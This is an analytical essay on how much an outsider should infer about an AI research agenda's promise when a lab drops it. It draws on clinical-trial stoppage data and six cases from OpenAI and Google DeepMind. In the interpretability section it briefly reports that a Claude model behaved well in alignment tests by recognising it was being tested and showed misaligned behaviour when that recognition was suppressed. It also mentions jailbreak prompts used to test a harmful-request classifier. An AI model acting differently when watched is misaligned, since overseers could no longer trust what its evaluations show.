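What a lab does after it quits an agenda can help distinguish duplication from failure. A lab that quit because a rival had succeeded has good reason to use the rival's published methods, while a lab that found the approach didn't work has little reason to. Suppose that 80% of labs that quit over duplication go on to use the rival's methods, compared with 10% of those that quit over bad results. In the example at the start, the outsider's probability that the agenda was unpromising was 35% after the exit. It should fall to 12% if the lab uses the rival's methods and rise to 66% if it doesn't.

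## How often projects stop for reasons other than results: clinical trials and drug programmes

No AI lab publishes a list of its dropped agendas with the reason for each, but medicine has records that come close. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, asks the sponsor of a trial (usually a company or a university) why the trial stopped early. Commercial databases track new drugs from the laboratory to approval or abandonment. Researchers have used both sources to measure the evidential share, which is how often projects end because of their results.

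How often projects stop for reasons other than results depends heavily on whether the project is a clinical trial or a drug programme. Results explain roughly 10% to 25% of the trials that stop early, but 70% or more of the drugs that companies abandon.

### Trials that stop early

The largest count comes from Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*. They collected sponsors' explanations for 28,561 trials that stopped early, some before enrolling any patients. They sorted the explanations by training BERT, a language model, on examples that people had already sorted. Most of those examples came from an earlier study by Pak, Rodriguez and Roth, who classified about 3,100 stopped trials by hand.

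Trials most often stopped because they could not enrol enough patients (36.67% of stops). Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report that 12.7% stopped over efficacy or safety. Their own counts of 2,197 trials stopped for negative reasons, such as a judgement that the drug would never show a benefit, and 977 stopped over safety add up to 11%. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Clinical Trials Stop* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2023), gave 10.4%. These differences are too small to matter here. Pak and his co-authors had found a clear negative outcome in 10.8% of their trials, and reasons unrelated to the drug's merits in 54.5%.

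The model made mistakes, but people also disagreed about how to label these explanations. On new examples the model scored between 0.70 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect, depending on whose labels were used. Agreement between pairs of human readers scored 0.66 to 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In tests on the original examples, the model classified enrolment problems almost perfectly. It did much worse on trials that stopped because of another study, the category closest to duplication by a rival.

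Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015), in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, read the explanations for why 905 trials stopped early. Each trial had enrolled at least one participant and posted some results in the registry.

| Why the trial stopped | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the trial | 193 | 21% |
| Too few participants | 350 | 39% |
| Unspecified business or strategic decision | 77 | 9% |
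| Problems in running the trial | 58 | 6% |
| Outside information, such as another trial's results | 51 | 6% |
| Lack of funding | 34 | 4% |
| Other stated reasons | 49 | 5% |
| No reason given | 93 | 10% |

In all, 68% of the trials stopped for reasons other than their own data. The 21% that stopped because of their data may include successes, since a sponsor may also stop a trial when the treatment is so clearly working that further testing would be hard to justify. Some of the 51 trials that stopped because of outside information ended because a similar treatment had failed elsewhere, which is also evidence about the treatment. Counting all 51 as stopped because of evidence would raise the 21% to 27%.

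A recent study of university hospitals seems to confirm these figures. Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 367 terminated trials in Germany and California and found that 22% had stopped for scientific reasons and 66% for non-scientific ones. Unlike Williams and colleagues, they counted a trial as stopped for scientific reasons if the evidence came from outside the trial. Without those 23 trials, the scientific share falls to 15%, which still includes four trials that stopped because the treatment worked.

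Only three of the 367 trials ended because the lead investigator left. A trial has a detailed protocol that another doctor can follow, but an AI research agenda may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so departures have probably done more damage at AI labs. Early trials do seem more vulnerable to disruption of this kind. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that stops caused by the relocation of a study or its key staff were more than twice as common in early Phase I, when researchers first give a drug to a few people.

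### How far to trust the stated reasons

Sponsors do not have to give a reason for stopping a trial, and the registry limits any reason they do give to 160 characters. EASE's *Reasons for abandoning clinical trials* (2015), a summary of a news report in *Science*, described the explanations as "often hazy". A company with disappointing data might prefer to write "business decision".

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues tested sponsors' stated reasons for stopping trials against independent genetic evidence. Many drugs act on the product of a particular gene. If natural variations in that gene affect people's risk of a disease, there is genetic support for using the drug against that disease, and drugs with such support are more likely to succeed. A cause unrelated to a drug's merits should stop trials with and without genetic support equally often.

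Trials that stopped for negative outcomes were less likely than other trials to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.61), as one would expect if many of the drugs targeted the wrong gene. The pattern also appeared in mouse data, where support meant that disabling the gene produced something like the human disease. The odds ratio in that data was 0.70, the lowest for any group of stopping reasons.

But trials that stopped over enrolment, study design or business decisions also had less genetic support than other trials. Only stops caused by unrelated events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, showed no link to genetic support. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues had not expected the result for trials stopped over enrolment, and they suggested that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they gave for stopping.

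The paper's referees raised two problems, recorded in Nature Genetics' *Peer Review Information*. One noted that few trials had stopped because of COVID-19, so the estimate for that group was imprecise and a weak baseline. Another suspected that cancer trials were distorting the comparison. These trials made up almost half of the stopped trials with a stated reason, they fail often, and inherited genes provide little evidence for how cancer drugs work. The published paper therefore reports cancer separately. The odds ratio for negative outcomes was 0.53 in cancer trials and 0.75 in other trials, so cancer alone does not explain that result.

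The stated reasons therefore probably understate how often evidence ends a trial, though it is hard to say by how much. If one in five enrolment failures really reflected evidence against the drug, the share of stoppages due to evidence would rise from about 13% to 20%. Even if a bad result lay behind every unspecified business decision and every missing explanation in the 905 trials, that share would be 40%, still a minority.

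### Drugs that companies abandon

When researchers count abandoned drugs instead of stopped trials, results become the main reason for stopping. Arrowsmith counted 108 Phase II failures from 2008 to 2010, of which 87 had a stated reason. Of those 87, 51% failed because the drug did not work well enough, 19% because of safety and 29% for strategic reasons. Results, meaning efficacy and safety together, therefore account for 70% of the failures with a stated reason. Across all 108 projects, that share would be 56% if the other 21 had all ended for strategic reasons and 76% if they had all ended because of results.

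*Phase II and Phase III attrition rates 2011-2012* (Arrowsmith and Miller, 2013) found that efficacy and safety accounted for an even higher share of failures in the next two years. Of the 105 failures with a stated reason, 56% were due to lack of efficacy and 28% to safety. Another 43 had no stated reason. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies had become less likely to drop drugs for strategic reasons, because the later count also included drugs that failed in Phase III or shortly afterwards.

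*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough of these counts. It covers 640 new treatments that entered their decisive trials between 1998 and 2008. The researchers searched regulatory filings, press releases, conference abstracts and investor calls for the reason each abandoned drug was dropped. By the end of 2015, 344 of the drugs had failed: 195 because of efficacy, 59 because of safety, 74 for commercial reasons and 16 for unknown reasons. Efficacy and safety together accounted for 77% of the failures with a known cause.

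Companies with annual revenue below $1 billion dropped 32% of their failed drugs for commercial reasons, compared with 12% at larger companies. A small company may run out of money while its drug still looks promising. Frontier labs are rich by this standard, but a research agenda inside one can resemble a small company if it depends on a few people and a compute budget that someone else controls.

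Khmelnitskaya (2021), in *Competition and Attrition in Drug Development*, estimated how often companies withdraw drugs for strategic reasons, without relying on the reasons companies state. She modelled how companies decide whether to continue a drug, given their rivals' projects, and estimated the model from the histories of experimental drugs, their trial outcomes and data on each disease. Strategic withdrawals made up 8.4% of all drugs lost in development, and as much as 35% for some diseases. The low average suggests that companies are not hiding large numbers of strategic decisions behind claims of clinical failure. However, she divided losses only into clinical failures and strategic withdrawals, so we can learn little from her estimate about reorganisations or departures.

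### When nothing appears in print

In medicine, stopped trials with unpublished results are less likely than published ones to have stopped because of their data, although outsiders often treat silence after a project ends as a sign that the results were bad. Williams and colleagues found that sponsors had published the main results in a journal for 46% of the trials that stopped because of their data, but for only 14% of those that stopped for other reasons. Of all the trials with a known reason for stopping, 24% had stopped because of their data. That share was 51% among the published trials and 16% (105 of 638) among the unpublished ones.

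Abandoned drugs show the same pattern. Hwang and colleagues found published results for 52% of the drugs that failed over efficacy, 53% of those that failed over safety and only 8% of those that companies dropped for commercial reasons. Among failures with a known cause, efficacy or safety was the reason for 77% overall but 64% of the unpublished ones.

A project that ends for an outside reason often has little to publish. In the trials that Williams and colleagues studied, the median target was 94 participants, but the median number enrolled was 21. Sponsors published the main results of only 6% of the trials that had enrolled a fifth of their target or less.

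AI labs may behave differently from trial sponsors. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results, whereas a lab has commercial reasons to hide a failed line of research from its rivals. If a lab left 90% of its failures and 90% of its interrupted projects unpublished, the lack of a publication would not help an outsider judge whether a project had failed or been interrupted.

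If a lab seldom publishes interrupted work, its silence about a project is not strong evidence that the project failed, even if the lab is very secretive about failures. Suppose that 24% of a lab's terminated projects stopped because of the evidence and the rest were interrupted for other reasons. If the lab published none of the failures and 10% of the interrupted projects, the share of failures among its unpublished terminations would be only slightly higher, at 26%.

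### Why the two counts differ

Most of the gap comes from what the registry counts as a stopped trial. If a trial runs to its planned end and shows that the drug does not work, the registry lists it as completed. Drugs usually fail this way. If the company then abandons the drug, the failure appears in a count of abandoned drugs but not in a count of stopped trials.

Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs in one trial each. A hundred trials stop early, 13 because of results and 87 for other reasons, and the companies abandon all 100 of those drugs. The other 900 trials finish, and the companies then abandon 300 more drugs because of the results and 50 more for commercial reasons. Results explain 13% of the stopped trials but 70% of the abandoned drugs (313 of 450). These numbers are invented, but they show that both shares can be correct for the same set of drugs.

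A stopped trial does not always end a drug's development, either. *Reasons for Premature Conclusion of Late Phase Clinical Trials* (Guinn, Wilhelm and Shoulson, 2020) identified 320 Phase III trials that had ended early, 70% of them for reasons other than safety, efficacy or futility. Among these were 102 trials of new drugs. The company also stopped developing the drug in about two-thirds of those cases but continued in the rest, so outside causes stop trials more often than they end programmes. A company that still believes in a drug can recruit patients at other hospitals or design an easier trial.

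The two kinds of count also cover different sponsors. The registry includes many university trials, which may have no company behind them to pay for a second attempt. But industry trials can also stop mostly for reasons other than results. *Drug development in psoriatic arthritis* found that business decisions explained 42% of terminations of trials for that disease, and failure to start explained another third. This is weak evidence, because there were only about 45 terminations and the study describes the explanations as incomplete.

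### What the shares do to the likelihood ratio

The share formula turns these counts into likelihood ratios. The figures below assume, as before, that an outsider starts at 50% and that a termination caused by results has a likelihood ratio of 10. They exclude terminations with missing reasons, except in the count by Williams and colleagues, where these make up 10% of the total.

| Count | Evidential share | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the project is unpromising |
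|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped trials (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | 13% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Terminated trials with posted results (Williams and colleagues) | 21% | 1.4 | 59% |
| Phase II drug failures (Arrowsmith) | 70% | 3.7 | 79% |
| Late-stage drug failures (Hwang and colleagues) | 77% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Drug failures from Phase II onwards (Arrowsmith and Miller) | 84% | 5.4 | 84% |

If AI agendas end for the same mix of reasons as stopped trials, an outsider who hears that a lab has dropped one should hardly change her view of whether it was promising. If they end for the same mix of reasons as drug programmes, she should become fairly confident that it was unpromising, though less confident than if she knew the result was bad, for which the ratio is 10.

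Better experiments would do little to close this gap. Even if results were never misleading, an evidential share of 13% would give a ratio of only 1.3, compared with 5.7 for a share of 70%. Doubts about the stated reasons do not close the gap either. Under the harsh assumption that raised the evidential share of the 905 trials to 40%, the ratio would be 2.0.

The figures for drug programmes are probably a little too high for a field where half of all agendas are promising, because the evidential share rises with the proportion of unpromising projects. Arrowsmith cites a Phase II success rate of 18% for 2008–2009. If four in five of those drugs were unpromising, then with the earlier values of b and g, the same pressures in a field where only half were unpromising would give an evidential share of 61% instead of 70%, and a ratio of 3.0.

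### Is a lab's agenda more like a trial or a drug programme?

An agenda looks more like a drug programme than a single trial, because a lab can run many experiments within it, just as a company can run several trials of one drug. When an experiment stops because chips are unavailable, the researchers can try again next month. Ending the whole agenda is a larger decision, which people who believe in the agenda will normally resist.

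AI experiments are also much faster than trials. Half of the terminated German trials that Yerunkar and colleagues studied had run for more than about 1,000 days, and many still had too few patients to answer their question. Many AI experiments take days or weeks, so a team that has worked on an agenda for two years will have seen many results. Its leaders may have decided from these results that the approach was failing, without waiting for a final test.

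AI labs also have no direct equivalent of the most common reason for stopping a trial, poor enrolment, since most agendas do not need to recruit patients. If terminations for poor enrolment and those with no stated reason were excluded, trial data would account for 42% of the remaining terminations that Williams and colleagues counted, and the likelihood ratio would be 2.0.

But this adjustment may remove too much. Researchers never get an answer from a trial without enough patients, or from many agendas without enough compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was reportedly short of chips, ended more like a trial that closed with 21 participants out of 94 than like a drug that failed in Phase III.

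The drug counts also come from projects that had reached fairly large tests in patients. A Phase III trial is expensive, and the company chooses its measure of success in advance, so the trial usually produces an answer. Hwang and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to drugs dropped at an earlier stage. Few AI agendas face a test like this. A small experiment may leave open whether a method would work on a frontier model, and a lab can end the agenda without finding out.

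The better comparison therefore depends on whether the agenda was seriously tested before it ended. Google DeepMind's group ran such a test before reducing its work on sparse autoencoders, so that decision is more like abandoning a drug after a trial. For an agenda that ended before any such test, the lower ratios in the table are a better guide.

An outsider often will not know whether a lab's termination of a project is more like a stopped trial or an abandoned drug. If she thinks lab terminations are split evenly between the two, the average evidential share is about 42%, midway between 13% for stopped trials and 70% for abandoned drugs. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2.0, which raises her probability from 50% to 67%.

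## How often at frontier labs: the cases counted

Records from medical research give two very different estimates of how often dropping a project is evidence that it failed, about 13% for stopped trials and 70% for abandoned Phase II drugs. Cases from frontier labs should show which estimate is closer to the rate there, but few are documented publicly well enough to count.

A case counts here only if the team had a research agenda and the lab stopped it. Several well-known dissolutions do not count. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team apparently did little or no technical research. OpenAI gave the Preparedness team's work to other staff, and at least some of AGI Readiness's projects were due to move to another team, so it is unclear whether OpenAI stopped either agenda. Google was moving about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbyists, without ending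 their work, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees feared that the group would become less independent and worse at finding risks in new models.

The count excludes Meta because the company says it remains committed to FAIR and has not said it ended the agenda Yann LeCun took with him. It excludes Jerry Tworek's approach to continual learning because OpenAI reportedly never gave it the resources to become a sustained line of work. It also excludes Sora because OpenAI closed the product but kept at least part of the research.

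That leaves six cases.

| Lab and agenda | When it ended | Lab's stated reason | Other reported reasons | Negative result published? | Work continued elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: robots that learn by trial and error in simulation | October 2020 | Too little data; other approaches gave faster progress | High costs | No | Yes, at other robotics groups |
| OpenAI: debate | About 2021 | None | Its proposers left | Yes, in December 2020 | Yes, at DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute |
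| OpenAI: Superalignment | May 2024 | The work would join OpenAI's wider research | Refused compute; dispute over priorities | No | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind: basic research on sparse autoencoders | March 2025 | Worse results than a simple baseline | None | Yes | Yes, at other groups |
| OpenAI: video models as a basis for robotics | 2026 | General-purpose models can control robots directly | Cost-cutting | No | Unknown |
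| Google DeepMind: AlphaFold | 2025–2026 | "The strategy has evolved" | Competition to build AI agents | No | Yes, at Isomorphic Labs |

All six cases come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An equally close search of Anthropic's, Meta's and xAI's records might find more, so the count does not show that those labs drop fewer agendas.

Some entries are open to question. OpenAI never announced that it had stopped working on debate, so the date is a guess based on what it published. It also said that Superalignment's work would continue, but the table includes Superalignment because OpenAI gave up the dedicated four-year programme, even if it kept some of the methods.

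AlphaFold is the clearest case in which an outsider would be wrong to infer failure from a dropped agenda. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and it won John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* cited a Financial Times report that DeepMind had broken up the team and moved most of the original authors to other projects. DeepMind confirmed the moves. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, said the lab had organised its work around "grand challenges" for nine years and was now also building Gemini-based systems to help scientists with many different problems.

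AlphaFold had largely reached its goal, which is a good reason to stop. Although that success was also a result, AlphaFold belongs with the non-evidential cases because the share formula assumes that 91% of the agendas ended by results are unpromising.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Only one of the six labs' explanations cites a published negative result. It came from Google DeepMind's interpretability group, which reported its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025.

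A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, then uses those features to rebuild the original list. Nobody knows which features a real language model uses, so researchers cannot check the dictionary directly.

Smith and colleagues therefore judged the technique on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, using 4,046 prompts. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of these prompts contained *jailbreaks* (wordings meant to trick a model into complying) that were not in the training data. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

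The group expected a classifier limited to a few features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less room to learn accidental quirks of the training data. But the linear probe, which can use all of the activations, did better, scoring 0.999 on those prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used a single feature could not fit the training data, and one that used about 20 did well only on familiar kinds of prompt.

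A further test partly explained the lost performance. The researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information that the classifier needed.

The technique did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The group removed such clues before comparing the methods. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

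*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was part of the outside evidence that helped persuade the group. It found that simple methods could match several of the technique's apparent successes, including spotting flaws in a dataset. But two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the DeepMind report, so treating the two as separate verdicts would count some of the same people's judgement twice.

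Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder, one that split all of a model's activations into understandable concepts, might not produce classifiers that worked better on unfamiliar prompts. If he is right, a good technique could easily fail the experiment, just as it could fail one run with too little compute, so the failure is weak evidence against the technique.

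Nanda, who leads the DeepMind group, replied that he had relied on much more than this experiment. He said the technique had failed at several other tasks, it had known technical flaws, and its few successes seemed contrived. He also said his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought some of them counted against interpretability research in general.

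In late 2025 the group announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks, and would now choose problems that mattered for safety and try the simplest methods first. One of its examples came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in alignment tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed that recognition by adjusting the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They derived the adjustment from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

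The group also explained why it had taken so long to change course. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing how much accuracy a useful tool would need. It felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether the approach would work. The group's persistence in that period was weak evidence that the approach was promising, since the group had hardly tested whether it worked.

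Even then, DeepMind did not abandon the technique. In December 2025 the group released a large new set of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said that basic research on such tools was still a low priority, but that the group hoped other researchers would find them useful. Google DeepMind's company announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), presented the release as a way to speed up safety research. Someone who read only that announcement could have concluded that the agenda was thriving.

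The group's wider change of approach also met with dissent from Leo Gao, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that reports of the death of the ambitious approach, complete reverse-engineering, were "greatly exaggerated". In 2022 researchers had needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao and his colleagues could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, they had trained new models specifically to be easy to interpret, which makes the comparison less direct. Gao was also giving his personal opinion. His argument is a reason to doubt that complete reverse-engineering has failed, but it offers little support for sparse autoencoders because his main example used a different method.

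### OpenAI's two exits from robotics

OpenAI's first exit from robotics is harder to classify. The company told VentureBeat that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, had led to faster progress. Wojciech Zaremba blamed a shortage of data and said the team had once thought it could go "very far" with data its systems generated themselves. He said pretraining offered "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'".

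OpenAI's robotics agenda was short of data, and its approach certainly needed a lot. After the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, its best system unscrambled a Rubik's Cube only 20% to 60% of the time. But Zaremba's claim that IQ points were easier to gain through pretraining compares two approaches, so it explains why OpenAI would prefer pretraining without showing that the robotics agenda would have missed its goal.

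VentureBeat suggested that money might also have mattered. Robotics is expensive, and OpenAI had recently accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and started selling access to GPT-3. Nobody at OpenAI confirmed this explanation.

The approach was dropped as a way to build capable robots mostly for reasons other than evidence against it, since Zaremba still believed in it for that purpose. Results probably played some part in dropping it as a route to artificial general intelligence, because he thought components were missing.

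OpenAI later returned to robotics. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that the company was hiring engineers to train multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text, for its partners' robots. This approach was much closer to the pretraining that Zaremba preferred. The return is therefore weaker evidence that the first agenda was promising than a return to trial and error in simulation would have been.

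The reasons for the second exit, in 2026, are just as unclear. OpenAI said that general-purpose models had turned out to control robots directly, which is again a comparison between approaches. The team's leader, Caitlin Kalinowski, had also resigned in March over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Her resignation had nothing to do with the team's results, and NPR (2026) quoted her as saying that she was proud of what the team had built. The company was also under pressure to cut costs. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors contributed.

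### Bounds on the evidential share

Of the six agendas, only DeepMind's research on sparse autoencoders clearly ended because of its results. The public record points to other causes for Superalignment and AlphaFold. The cause is unclear for the remaining three, debate and the two robotics agendas.

The evidential share is 1 in 6 (17%) if none of the three unclear agendas ended because of results, and 4 in 6 (67%) if all three did. With the same assumptions as in the medical comparison, the likelihood ratio is between 1.3 and 3.4, so an outsider who started at 50% should end up between 57% and 77%.

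This range covers most of the gap between stopped trials and abandoned drugs, so the lab cases do not show which comparison is better. They do count against either extreme, because labs dropped some agendas over results and others for different reasons.

The bounds also depend heavily on which cases are counted. If DeepMind's retreat from complete reverse-engineering were added as a separate agenda ended by results, the bounds would be 2 in 7 and 5 in 7, or 29% and 71%. Someone who accepted OpenAI's statement that Superalignment's work continued, and who regarded AlphaFold as finished rather than dropped, would instead remove those two cases, which would make the bounds 25% and 100%.

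Six cases would be a very small sample even if every cause were known. If they were a random sample of all terminations and results had caused one of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all terminations caused by results would run from below 1% to 64%. If results had caused four, the interval would run from 22% to 96%.

Still, an outsider would probably learn more by finding out what happened in the three unclear cases than by adding a few equally unclear ones. If 70% of terminations were evidential, as for Phase II drugs, a random sample of six would contain at most one evidential termination only about 1% of the time. If 13% were, as for stopped trials, the sample would contain four or more only about 0.3% of the time. A reliable account of why OpenAI left robotics and debate could therefore make one of the two comparisons look much less plausible.

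### Which terminations become public

The six cases are not a random selection. Reporters learned about Superalignment because its leaders resigned and one of them criticised the company in public. If a team tries an idea for a year, gets poor results and moves on, nobody has much reason to tell a journalist. News coverage therefore probably makes labs seem to drop agendas for reasons other than failure more often than they do.

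This effect could be large. Suppose labs end 100 agendas, half because of results. If the public hears about 10 of the 50 that ended for other reasons and 2 of the 50 that ended because of results, the evidential share among known cases is 2 in 12, or 17%. This equals the lower bound, although the true share is 50%.

Smith and colleagues had a finding to publish, but an agenda that fades away after a reorganisation may leave none, so its termination can stay hidden. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind engineer who said that when something is badly underperforming, Google's usual answer is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". The engineer was discussing a leadership change in August 2026, which followed long delays to a Gemini model. Google said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Such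 a reshuffle could still end several small agendas unrelated to Gemini's problems, and outsiders might never hear of them.

If agendas dropped because of their results were twice as likely to become public as those dropped for other reasons, they would make up 67% of public cases when they were only 50% of all cases. Nobody has measured either bias. The first is probably stronger for safety teams, whose disputes get a lot of coverage, and the second for obscure projects whose staff move to other work.

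How much these biases matter depends on how the outsider learned of the termination. If she read about it in a newspaper, she needs the evidential share among terminations that newspapers report, so the missing cases are irrelevant. If she noticed only that a lab had stopped publishing on a subject, she needs the share among quiet terminations. The table provides little evidence about quiet terminations, because nearly all of its cases attracted public attention.

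### Restrictions on publishing

Labs have also become less willing to publish, which makes it harder to interpret an agenda that has stopped producing papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research papers. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quoted passages from the report describing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" today, meaning the Google research behind modern language models.

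The scientists also said that DeepMind had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models and work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A poor result for Google's own models is close to a private negative result, although it may concern a finished product rather than a research agenda.

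DeepMind published its negative findings on sparse autoencoders days before the Financial Times report, so the restrictions did not stop every negative result. But that research supported no major product, and rivals would have gained little commercially from the findings. The lab may be much less open about a failed way of training Gemini.

Tighter publication rules may also drive researchers away. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a data firm, showing that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki noted that the decline had coincided with the new rules and suggested that they had made the lab less attractive. The timing is weak evidence, since Nolan's sources pointed out that rivals were also offering a great deal of money. But if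 Zeki is right, the rules both hide why agendas are dropped and cause some of the departures that lead to agendas being dropped.

At OpenAI, the dispute was about economic research. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four people who said the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that in a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

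OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the scope of its economic research. WIRED also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had urged the company to lead responsibly and take responsibility for outcomes. The complaint and the reply can both be true, since a team can study more subjects while publishing less about one of them. The complaint suggests that commercial interests can influence what OpenAI publishes, but it does not show that the company hides failed technical research, because it is about unwelcome findings on AI's effects.

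Such restrictions change what an outsider should infer when a lab drops an agenda and publishes nothing. Suppose half of a lab's terminations are failures, caused by the results, and the other half are interruptions that leave nothing to publish. If the lab publishes half of its failures, every 100 terminations include 25 unpublished failures and 50 interruptions, so a third of the unpublished terminations are failures. If it publishes only a tenth of its failures, that share rises to 45 in 95, or 47%. An outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that the agenda was unpromising should raise it to 64% in the first case and 69% in the second.

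This calculation assumes she knows the agenda has ended. But under an embargo, a lab may also stop publishing on research that is succeeding, and it may be least willing to publish the work it considers most valuable.

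## When a neutral-looking cause still carries information

Most of the calculations so far assume that a non-evidential cause ends promising and unpromising agendas equally often. Clinical trials give a reason to doubt this, because even trials that stopped over enrolment or business decisions had less genetic support than other trials. If reorganisations, departures and compute shortages also end a lab's weaker agendas more often, an outsider who correctly identifies one of these causes should still become somewhat more doubtful about the agenda.

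The formula needs only a small change. Let *u* be the probability that a non-evidential cause ends an unpromising agenda, and *p* the probability that it ends a promising one. The likelihood ratio is then

LR = [u + (1 − u)b] / [p + (1 − p)g]

With b = 0.5 and g = 0.05 as before, setting both u and p to 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.65/0.335, or about 1.9. Setting u to 0.4 and p to 0.2 keeps their average at 0.3 but raises the ratio to 0.70/0.24, or about 2.9. An outsider who started at 50% should end up at 74% in the second case, compared with 66% in the first.

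If she knows that a non-evidential cause ended the agenda, the ratio is u/p. In this example it is 2, which raises her estimate from 50% to 67%. A neutral cause would have left it at 50%, and roughly 90% would be right if results had ended the agenda.

The most direct way for u to exceed p is for managers to rank the agendas before cutting them. A lab that has to cut its research budget by a tenth will drop the agendas its managers rank lowest. If their ranking is at all accurate, it will drop unpromising agendas more often than promising ones.

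Researchers may also leave because their work is faltering. Suppose a lead researcher has a 15% chance of leaving within a year when experiments are going well and a 30% chance when they are going badly. If experiments go badly for 60% of unpromising agendas and 20% of promising ones, the lead researcher has a 24% chance of leaving an unpromising agenda and an 18% chance of leaving a promising one. Bad experiments double the chance of leaving, but a departure is only about 1.3 times as likely for an unpromising agenda, because many leaders of unpromising agendas have not yet had bad results and many others leave for unrelated reasons.

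A lab may also refuse an agenda compute after seeing bad results. Suppose 50% of unpromising agendas and 5% of promising ones have had bad results, and the lab refuses compute to 80% of the agendas with bad results and 20% of the rest. It then refuses compute to 50% of unpromising agendas and 23% of promising ones, so unpromising agendas are refused about 2.2 times as often. An outsider who attributed these terminations to a compute shortage would be partly wrong, because some of the refusals were responses to bad results that the lab had kept private.

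The bias can also run the other way. Rivals are most eager to hire researchers whose work is going well, so poaching may end more promising agendas than unpromising ones. If u is 0.2 and p is 0.4, the ratio is 1.4, lower than if both were 0.3. The ratio can even fall below 1 when a successful rival duplicates the work.

### Selective and wholesale cuts

How much an outsider can learn from an agenda ending in a reorganisation depends on how many agendas the reorganisation ends. If it ends 15% of a lab's unpromising agendas and 5% of its promising ones, an unpromising agenda is three times as likely to end as a promising one. If it ends 95% and 85%, an unpromising agenda is only about 1.1 times as likely to end, although the gap is ten percentage points in both cases.

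The managers could have judged agendas just as well in the larger reorganisation. Suppose they give every agenda a score, the scores of each kind of agenda follow a bell curve, and promising agendas score 0.6 standard deviations higher on average. Ending every agenda below a low cut-off gives the first pair of percentages, and using a high cut-off gives the second.

| Reorganisation | Unpromising agendas ended | Promising agendas ended | Ratio for an ended agenda (towards unpromising) | Ratio for a surviving agenda (towards promising) |
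|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 15% | 5% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Intermediate | 62% | 38% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wholesale | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 3.0 |

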